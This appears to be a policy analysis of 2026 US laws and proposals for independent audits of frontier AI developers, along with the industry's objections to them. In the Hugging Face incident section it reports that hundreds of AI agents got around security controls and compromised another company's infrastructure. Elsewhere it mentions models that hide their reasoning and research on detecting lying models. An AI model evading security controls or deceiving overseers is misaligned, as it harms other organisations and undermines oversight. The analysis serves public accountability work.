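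The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Curran and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, became co-sponsors on the day of the House vote.

### Why this clause survived

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although they had disagreed over other Illinois bills that spring. Fortune (2026) reports that in April OpenAI was backing a bill to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm, and that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". On the day of the House vote, the Daily Herald quoted Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez: "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever".

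OpenAI's support was more surprising, since it had opposed SB 1047. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that even Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, was pleasantly surprised. After the signing, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary praised the audits in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* because they meant the state would not have to rely on companies "simply asserting that they have complied".

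OpenAI also had a strategic reason to support the bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sets out the company's plan for "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that become the basis for a national standard (Lehane, 2026). He lists independent audits among the core elements but argues that federal experts should carry out "highly technical reviews", so OpenAI's support for a compliance audit does not extend to model evaluations run by states.

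TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected after the rewrite. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Bos (2026) made a similar argument to the House for the trade association NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, warning that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors". Bos also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk. Neither provision is in the final law, and the House did not amend the bill.

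After the vote, NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove the audit clause. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from another trade association, urged Illinois to first study whether qualified auditors existed, as Virginia was doing. The lack of standards is a problem because the Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" without assigning anyone to write them for AI safety. But much of the first audit will consist of comparing a company's promises with its records, which is a more familiar task than judging whether a model is safe.

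The audit's modest scope and late start probably helped the bill, but they cannot be the only reason it passed, because lawmakers dropped California's 2025 clause, which was even more modest and would have started two years later. By May 2026, California and New York had already required the largest developers to publish frameworks, so the audit was the only major new burden. Two of the companies it would affect most were also asking for the bill to pass. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* likewise points to a "sudden change of heart" by a key participant in the debate. The companies' support is the clearest difference from the earlier bills, although it does not prove that the clause would have failed without it.

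The Act also allows for the national standard that OpenAI wants. A developer can comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Under a federal standard without audits, developers would still have to meet the Illinois audit requirement unless Congress overrode it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the similar provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

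## Federal and Californian plans for licensed and state-assigned auditors, 2026

An auditor in Illinois needs no licence, and a developer with a weak safety plan can still pass the audit. Several American plans of 2026 are meant to fix one or both problems. A federal draft would license auditors and have them judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. California has created a system for recognising auditors, though the two laws behind it do not require anyone to hire one. A bill introduced there in December would let the state choose the evaluators and station them inside the largest developers.

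### A federal licence for auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that lawmakers publish for comment before introducing a bill. Its requirements for frontier AI frameworks, model reports and serious incidents largely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

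The draft goes further than those laws on audits. Each large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models by agreement with developers, would license the IVOs. It would also set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which summarises the federal draft alongside California's own bill.

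The developer would still hire its auditor, but only from licensed firms. CAISI could suspend or revoke a licence, so an IVO that was too lenient with one client could lose all its clients. Illinois has no such penalty for a careless auditor.

An IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the Act and whether its safeguards were adequate to control catastrophic risks. If a developer promised one day of testing for knowledge of biological weapons and kept the promise, an Illinois auditor would have no deviation to report, but an IVO could report that one day is too short. But judging adequacy is harder than comparing promises with records, and two competent IVOs could disagree about how much testing is enough. CAISI would have to settle many such questions in its standards within the first year.

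IVOs would have a right of access to unredacted materials, records and personnel. The right to question staff improves on Illinois's law, which mentions only "materials". Developers could still impose reasonable security measures and limit access to protect trade secrets. The list does not clearly include the model itself, so an IVO might have to judge safeguards that it had no clear right to test. The draft's separate programme for testing models would be voluntary.

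Each report would describe the IVO's methods, the materials it reviewed, any limits on its work and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it found. An IVO might also have to update an earlier report if a model showed unexpected abilities. CAISI's director could order extra audits to check earlier findings or to respond to a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. A developer whose agents had just broken into another company could therefore be audited straight away instead of up to six months later.

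Six months is a short interval between audits this extensive. If each audit cost the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for moderate assurance, a developer would spend at least $2 million a year and have auditors in its offices for much of the year.

The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If that rule applied to a missing audit, a developer whose audit was 180 days overdue could owe $180 million. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum still thinks the draft's penalties may be less strict than the states', because the state laws do not clearly cap what a developer could owe for a single day.

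### Three years of preemption

In return for these duties, developers would get relief from some state laws. For three years, states could not pass, keep or enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. Laws of general application would still apply, as would rules on how companies offer or use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to most affect the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

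This is much narrower than an earlier attempt at preemption, a moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. The moratorium would originally have lasted ten years and covered AI systems as well as models.

If the draft became law on July 1, 2027, Illinois would probably lose the power to enforce its audit duty before the first audits began in 2028. Developers would need their first IVO audit by July 1, 2028, and would have had about five by the time preemption ended in July 2030. Without preemption, Illinois would have required two or three audits in the same period, none of which would have had to assess whether the safeguards were adequate. After preemption ended, state laws could apply again in addition to the federal duties, because only the preemption clause expires.

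On audits alone, this looks like a good bargain. It also addresses the trade associations' complaint that Illinois requires audits without national standards or certified auditors. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal law by seeking injunctions.

But states would lose their powers immediately, while the audits could start a year later and would depend on CAISI licensing enough firms in time. CAISI belongs to an administration that has so far kept federal testing voluntary. If CAISI were slow to issue licences, developers could temporarily face neither a state nor a federal audit. Congress could remove most of this risk by starting preemption only once the first IVO reports arrived.

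The public might also learn less about individual companies under the federal draft than under Illinois law, which requires each developer to publish at least a summary of its own audit's findings. Under the draft, CAISI would receive the audit results and could refer problems to the Attorney General. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes CAISI's public reports as summaries of "aggregate" findings, so readers might learn that some developers had weak safeguards but not which ones.

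The line between development and use is also unclear. A state could probably still require a chatbot to tell users that it is not human. If a state required a developer to retrain a model before release so that it did not encourage self-harm, the developer could argue that the law regulated development. Courts might need much of the three years to decide such cases.

As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. In November, three other members of Congress released a competing plan, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

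### California recognises auditors without ordering audits

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for standards and independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

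In July, an Assembly committee considered a version of SB 813 that had two kinds of standard. (Lawmakers amended the bill again before Newsom signed it.) A "minimum compliance standard" would help an auditor decide whether an AI system meets Californian law. An "advanced safety standard" would help an IVO decide whether the system does substantially better than the law requires. For a frontier developer, the minimum standard might cover how to check that the company had followed its published framework, while the advanced standard could cover whether that framework controls the risks well enough.

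A seven-member commission would write the standards. Under the July version, the governor would appoint five members: two from AI businesses and one each from academia, civil society and a group representing workers. The other two would be the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose. Encode, the AI safety group, objected that this gave the governor too much control, and McNerney agreed to let the leaders of each legislative chamber make one appointment.

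SB 813 gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A good audit could therefore help the company's defence. But companies that expect bad results have a reason not to volunteer, because the audit could help the person suing. New York's hiring law had a similar weakness, even though its audits were compulsory.

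Neither law orders an audit, because both deal with the earlier problem of deciding who counts as an auditor. Californian lawmakers had put audit clauses in versions of at least four bills since 2025, covering frontier models, health care and companion chatbots, but none of these clauses had become law as of July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must follow, and what happens to auditors who do poor work. It based this conclusion partly on a letter in which trade associations opposed AB 1405 and called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent".

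The California Chamber of Commerce, which had signed that letter, also opposed SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it. It argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as medicine and transport, and preferred established standards bodies with thousands of experts. It also worried that voluntary standards could become binding in practice without the public consultation that state regulations normally need. In response, the committee suggested that working groups draft each standard and that the commission adopt them through the state's usual rule-making process.

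Two other Californian bills would have required yearly independent audits of companion chatbots, under professional standards set by the Attorney General. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by September 15, so the committee's July tally may be out of date for chatbots. Moses confirms that California does not require audits of frontier developers.

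The criteria for becoming an IVO are due by May 1, 2027, and the registry starts in 2029. Illinois's auditors, who have no official standards for AI safety, may find California's useful before then. The Illinois law shares many duties with SB 53, so a Californian standard for auditing compliance with SB 53 would also apply to much of the Illinois law.

### Virginia and Massachusetts

Early versions of Virginia's 2026 bill SB 384 would have created a licensing scheme for IVOs similar to the federal draft's. The enacted law instead directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an IVO framework might work. A study costs little and could show how many qualified firms exist, but it doesn't bring those firms new clients in the meantime.

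In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). This would be stronger than Illinois's requirement, which is for a compliance audit rather than a model evaluation. But the Senate put the provision in an economic development bill, and the House version does not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30, and the bill dies if they do not finish by January 5, 2027.

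### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic published one plan for outside evaluation in June 2026 and circulated another privately in the autumn. In an essay that June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed high safety standards. He called for a qualified third party to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen these risks.

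The framework Anthropic released with the essay has more generous terms for evaluators than the federal draft, judging by the passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Evaluators would get the developer's most capable models, unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own review, stating whether they disagreed with the developer's claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They could criticise the developer freely as long as they kept confidential information secret.

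Anthropic also suggested that the government or a pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. It proposed exploring a licensing system but did not require licences for the first evaluations, which would begin within six months of the law's enactment.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would need no licence and that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this point was "not precise enough" and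 that it would rewrite it.

There is a reasonable case for doing without licences, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and a slow licensing office could keep good ones out. A hostile administration could also refuse a licence to an evaluator that had embarrassed a company it favoured. Without licences, though, someone else has to keep out unqualified or lenient evaluators, and developers have little incentive to do so.

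The leaked bill differs more seriously from Amodei's proposal on the power to block a model. Amodei proposed keeping a model off the market if it did not meet the standards, whereas the bill would require the government to prove that disaster was close before blocking one. If an evaluator found that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons failed one time in five, that would be a good reason to delay the release, but a judge might not accept it as proof that an attack was imminent.

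### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised the company's infrastructure, according to Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. She told Newsweek that the scale and sophistication were "shocking even by AI safety-research standards".

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it is unclear whether this attack met the threshold, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). This is probably because the state laws tie several kinds of critical incident to actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, and agents can break into a company's computers without causing any of these. Much of what the public knows about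 the summer's loss-of-control incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to report them.

Newsom referred to "recent incidents" when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Nine days later he issued an executive order telling state agencies to speed up work on the two laws. The order also asked for recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. Two bills introduced on December 7 contain the resulting report's recommendations and in places go further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

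### The ASSURE Act

One of the two is AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would amend SB 53 and have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. A developer could not pick a lenient firm, as it can in Illinois, or wait for an evaluator it liked, as Anthropic could when it invited METR. Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, chairs the committee that added the short-lived audit clause to SB 53 in 2025.

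The new bill would define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 and the Illinois law require revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on training but has no product to sell would therefore be a large developer under the new bill, but not under the existing laws unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue. The federal draft would not cover such a laboratory at all, because even an ordinary "frontier developer" would need revenue above $50 million.

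The bill would also lower the computing threshold for frontier models from 10^26 calculations to 10^25, Mowshowitz reports. It would add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to the catastrophic risks the law covers. Developers would have to assess their models for these risks before using them internally or releasing them.

The duty to assess internal use would give embedded evaluators something to check early. If a developer planned to let several hundred agents attack a simulated company, an auditor who visits once a year would read about the test months later. An evaluator working in the building could ask beforehand whether the agents might reach the real internet, and warn the state if the answer was unsatisfactory.

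How well this worked would depend on the evaluators' access. Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill does not specify what they could see or who would pay them. If they could see only documents, they would be compliance auditors permanently based at the company. To test safeguards properly, they would need access to at least the model versions that staff use internally. The EU's rules for evaluating general-purpose models already allow employee-level access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* advises settling access in advance, and this applies to laws as well as contracts.

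Evaluators who spend years working closely with the same developer's engineers may start to share their assumptions or hope for a job at the company. The state could reduce this problem by moving evaluators between companies, which is easier if it assigns them.

Developers would have 24 hours to report the newly covered incidents, rather than the 15 days SB 53 normally allows, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. It could also suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. The state could therefore respond to a serious danger found by an evaluator without waiting for the developer to act.

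The companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and customers. An independent verifier would have to check the figures. The verifier could hardly rely on policy documents, because the figures describe how developers use their machines.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both bills with Encode and Secure AI Project, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. Mowshowitz supports the bill if lawmakers fix some technical problems, and reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, have praised it. Their employers may view a power to halt training differently.

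California lawmakers begin the session in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A Californian law normally takes effect the following January, so embedded evaluators could not start before 2028 unless two-thirds of lawmakers agreed to bring the law into force sooner. Illinois's first audits are due to begin at about the same time. The federal draft could stop both, since it would preempt state laws on model development for three years. Even if Congress does nothing, California is among the targets of a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state AI laws, Moses notes.

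### Who controls each kind of audit

| Plan | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, from firms with a federal licence | The developer, which retains the firm | Unredacted materials, records and staff | CAISI; the public gets aggregate findings |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | A company that wants an audit | That company | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, subject to AB 1405's reporting rules |
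| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | The developer | Possibly the government or a pooled fund | Unredacted risk reports and the most capable models | The public, through the evaluator's own review |
| ASSURE Act, AB 1 (introduced) | The state | Not specified in the author's summary | Not specified in the author's summary | Presumably the state |

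## Why developers resist outside access

Technology trade associations usually tell lawmakers that they support accountability for AI developers, then object to what an audit would expose, what it would cost or who would carry it out. Several of their objections are much stronger against publishing an audit's findings than against letting an auditor see the evidence.

### Trade secrets

The June 2026 federal draft would let licensed auditors read a developer's unredacted records and question its staff. Patrick Hedger of the trade association NetChoice warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

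Frontier developers have valuable secrets, such as which mixtures of training data work and which expensive experiments failed. A rival that learned even one of these could save months.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. Under US law, a company keeps its rights in a trade secret as long as it takes reasonable steps to protect it. It would lose those rights by publishing the secret, but not by showing it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Protecting trade secrets can therefore be a good reason to resist publication, but it is a much weaker reason to keep auditors out.

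Trade secrets and safety information are harder to separate when the secret is itself evidence of danger. Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes its model more capable but also teaches it to hide its reasoning. An auditor could hardly explain the risk without describing the method. According to a person familiar with past dealings with the developers, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

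After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three METR researchers investigate at its offices for six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the attack. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. Trade secrecy is a good explanation for the redactions, but not for the six-day limit.

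How much a company needs to reveal depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

In one experiment, the networks estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing the model's internals helped only slightly, while more queries and a larger network helped more. On this evidence, a vendor could keep the internals of its hiring software secret and still allow a good fairness audit, provided the auditor could send enough queries.

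In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. This time, access to the internals was decisive, because faking many layers of internal signals is harder than swapping one answer. Offering extra queries instead of internal access might therefore be a fair compromise in an ordinary fairness audit, but it would help a developer that cheats. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

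### Theft and misuse

Security is a better reason for caution than commercial secrecy, because a leak could harm people outside the company. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. An audit report that explains how to get nerve agent instructions from a chatbot is also dangerous. The Chamber of Progress made a similar point about published safety plans when it opposed California's SB 53.

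Developers can reduce these risks through structured access. Brundage and colleagues describe several of the controls below. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators from working for two developers at once.

| Control | Risk it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A secure room at the developer's offices, or a monitored laptop for remote work | Auditors copying files | Auditors remember what they read |
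| A log of every query | Auditors misusing a model that has no safeguards | The developer can see what the auditor suspects |
| A limit on how much data can leave | Theft of the weights | Short secrets fit within any limit |
| A confidentiality agreement with penalties | Deliberate leaks | Penalties cannot undo a leak, and the agreement may silence a worried auditor |
| Dividing the work among several auditors | One person learning everything | An auditor may miss a problem that spans two parts |
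| A ban on working for two developers at once | Secrets reaching a rival | There are fewer auditors to go round, and each depends more on one client |
| Telling the developer first and the public later | Criminals using a flaw before the developer fixes it | The developer may use the delay to press for cuts |

A limit on outgoing data protects weights well because they are so large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. If the auditor's connection let out one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take about five and a half years. But many thousands of pages of notes on how the developer trained the model would fit within one day's limit.

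This may be why companies also want employees to observe embedded evaluators as they work, an arrangement that Reuters reports is under discussion. An observer might deter an evaluator from taking notes for a rival, but engineers may speak less frankly with a colleague in the room.

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only approved code, can protect the secrets of both a developer and an outside auditor. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a biology data set from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in the same enclave. The enclave hid the model from the institute and the data from Anthropic, and it produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. Once the model and data were in place,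 the evaluation took less than two hours.

Brundage and colleagues note that OpenMined's method has been tried only on small systems that were not in production. Anthropic could also refuse any test in the trial. Such a veto is reasonable when a trial is voluntary, but it would defeat the purpose of a legal right of access. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes over access, and a law could let a mediator or regulator make the final decision.

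Auditors would also become targets for hackers. A firm that audits five developers might hold sensitive files from all five, so an attacker would need to break into only one company to get them. In 2017 the accounting firm Deloitte confirmed that hackers had broken into an email system containing clients' messages. No similar theft from an AI auditor appears to have been made public. Keeping the evidence on the developer's computers reduces the risk, but a thief could still connect remotely with an auditor's stolen password. Having auditors work on site prevents this, but it makes audits slower and requires more travel.

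### Users' conversations

In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in their copyright lawsuits. OpenAI objected that this would invade the privacy of users who had nothing to do with the dispute. The courts upheld the order, partly because identifying details were removed and there were limits on who could read the conversations.

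OpenAI's concern was reasonable, because people can be identifiable even without their names. In 2006, AOL published search records from about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. A long chatbot conversation can reveal far more about a person than search records do.

Most audits do not require access to users' conversations, however. A compliance auditor can read a company's release records, and a model evaluator can write new prompts. Conversations matter for questions about real use, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers to suicidal people. The company could search its own records and give the auditor only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the company's judgement of which answers were dangerous. The auditor could check that judgement by reading a few hundred of the conversations in a secure room,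 with names removed, which would expose far fewer users than handing over the full records.

### Cost and delay

In its testimony on the Illinois bill, NetChoice (2026) argued that money spent on auditors is money not spent on AI capabilities or safety research, and that start-ups would suffer most. The table follows the rough estimates of Brundage and colleagues, taking $500,000 for a basic frontier audit and $1 million for a deeper one:

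| Company's yearly revenue | One basic audit | One deeper audit | Two deeper audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| $500 million | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.004% |

Audit fees do not fall in proportion to a developer's revenue, because testing a small company's model for knowledge of biological weapons takes much the same experts and tests. Financial regulation has a similar effect. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers public companies' financial controls, cost larger companies more but burdened smaller ones more heavily.

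NetChoice is therefore right that a fixed cost hurts start-ups more, but the Illinois audit duty does not apply to them unless they belong to a larger group. The duty starts at $500 million in revenue, and at that level even two deeper audits a year would cost 0.4% of revenue. In July 2026, two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), cited the burden on "small businesses and startups" in arguing against a Massachusetts bill. By their own description, that bill too would require audits only of large frontier developers.

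The argument is stronger against other proposals. California's ASSURE Act would cover companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, even if they sell nothing. If such a company had to pay $1 million for its evaluators, that would be up to 1% of its research budget. New York City's Introduction 2602 would require outside validation of AI systems in general. That could be a serious expense for a software company with $5 million in revenue, though validating a simple product should cost much less than a frontier audit.

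The fees also exclude the time a developer's own staff spend finding records and answering questions. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper over time, but auditors may spend the savings on more extensive tests.

Outside testing before a release can also delay it. Charnock and colleagues report that developers have kept such testing short, typically to days rather than weeks. If a developer releases a model every two months and testing begins only when the model is finished, the EU code's 20 business days would take up nearly half the time between releases. An Illinois audit does not delay releases, because the auditor checks the company's compliance once a year.

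Testing could start earlier, though. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Evaluators could then prepare their tests on early versions and save the last few days for the final version.

### Doubts about auditors' competence

When it asked for a veto in Illinois, CCIA (2026) said that before requiring audits, a state should establish whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need licences. The letter that CCIA and SIIA sent to Massachusetts repeats most of this text. Their objection was stronger there because the bill would have required audits from January 2027, only six months after the letter, while Illinois gave auditors until 2028 to prepare.

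There is good evidence that testing AI systems is hard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees benefits in outside assessment, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend to measure. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

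Even an auditor with deep access can be wrong. In their third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained networks as lie detectors for four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, they did little better than guessing on some models. An auditor who tested a detector only on the kind of lie it had trained on might report that it was almost perfect.

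But unreliable measurement affects developers' own tests just as much. If nobody can reliably measure whether a model lies, a developer's statement that its model is honest is also unreliable, and an outsider is more likely to admit this. The problem is much smaller for compliance audits, which mostly compare a developer's promises with its records.

The shortage of auditors may also shrink once auditing firms can expect steady work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI and may not want to upset a leading supplier, so such investment can add evaluators without making them independent.

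### Written findings in court

NetChoice's Illinois testimony deals with fines for failing to get an audit. Developers' lawyers probably also worry about lawsuits that use an audit as evidence, which the testimony doesn't address. The think tank American Action Forum predicts in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that if an AI system causes harm, regulators will probably start with the company's own documents.

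Suppose an American auditor reports that a chatbot's self-harm filter failed one test in five. The developer changes nothing, and three months later a user dies after the filter fails. After reading the published summary, the family's lawyers could ask a court to order the release of the full report and the auditor's working papers. They could use the report to show that the auditor had warned the developer, even if the developer disputed the auditor's figure. If the developer had ignored the warning, they could also ask for punitive damages.

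Attorney-client privilege lets companies keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court if the purpose was to get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a failed test by telling its lawyer about it. An independent auditor's work is even harder to protect. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let an accounting firm withhold its working papers from the tax authorities, reasoning that an independent auditor has a duty to the public as well as to the client.

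Hiring an expert through a lawyer does not always keep the expert's report from people suing the company. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer would have trouble arguing that an audit required by law existed only to help its lawyers.

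An auditor's confidentiality agreement does not bind a judge who orders the audit disclosed. Illinois exempts audit papers held by the state from public records requests, but a court might still be able to order the developer to produce its own copy. A judge can restrict sensitive pages to the lawyers and their experts, which protects trade secrets from rivals but leaves the evidence in the case. If a family sued over a death and the company had repaired a filter afterward, federal rules would generally stop the family from using the repair to prove negligence. Those rules would not cover a warning that came before the death.

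Lawmakers could protect audits more strongly. In 1993 Oregon gave companies an evidentiary privilege for their own environmental audits, and other states followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) preferred to reduce penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. The EPA's approach would suit AI better because it rewards developers for looking for problems, while a privilege could deny the family in the example its best evidence.

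Refusing an audit also carries legal risk. A company can be negligent for failing to discover a danger it should have known about, and a good audit or a prompt repair can help its defence. Written findings pose the greatest legal risk to a developer that expects not to act on the warnings in them.

### Reasons that companies do not give

The evidence that companies resist audits for fear of embarrassment is indirect, because they do not give lawmakers this reason. Some of it comes from their negotiations with evaluators in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey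 Hinton set conditions that month for embedding evaluators in the two companies.

In private, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both still wanted strict control on October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8, according to Stan. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

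These replies are consistent with a real fear of leaks, but a company that wanted to hide bad results could ask for the same powers. Both companies could also soon go public, at valuations that Reuters puts in the trillions of dollars. A report that cut a trillion-dollar valuation by 1% would cost shareholders $10 billion, which is 10,000 times the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. The companies could therefore fear embarrassment more than the fine.

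What a company cuts from a report would help show its motive. A company that removed a training method but left in how often the model failed was probably worried about rivals, while one that removed the failure rate was more likely worried about its reputation. A regulator with the full report could make this comparison, but the public cannot.

Developers can also profit from secrecy when they have nothing shameful to hide. Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Tech Brew (2025) that rivals can exploit anything a developer reveals, which gives the developer at least some incentive not to keep its public documentation up to date.

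### Why some developers support audits

Trade associations do not speak for every developer. NetChoice noted at the end of its Illinois testimony that its views were not necessarily those of its members, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill it opposed.

Some developers may prefer audits to unpredictable government intervention. In 2026 the White House used export control law to order Anthropic to block foreign users from its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic cut off all users to avoid breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum. A yearly audit with published rules would be much less disruptive than losing every customer for a model.

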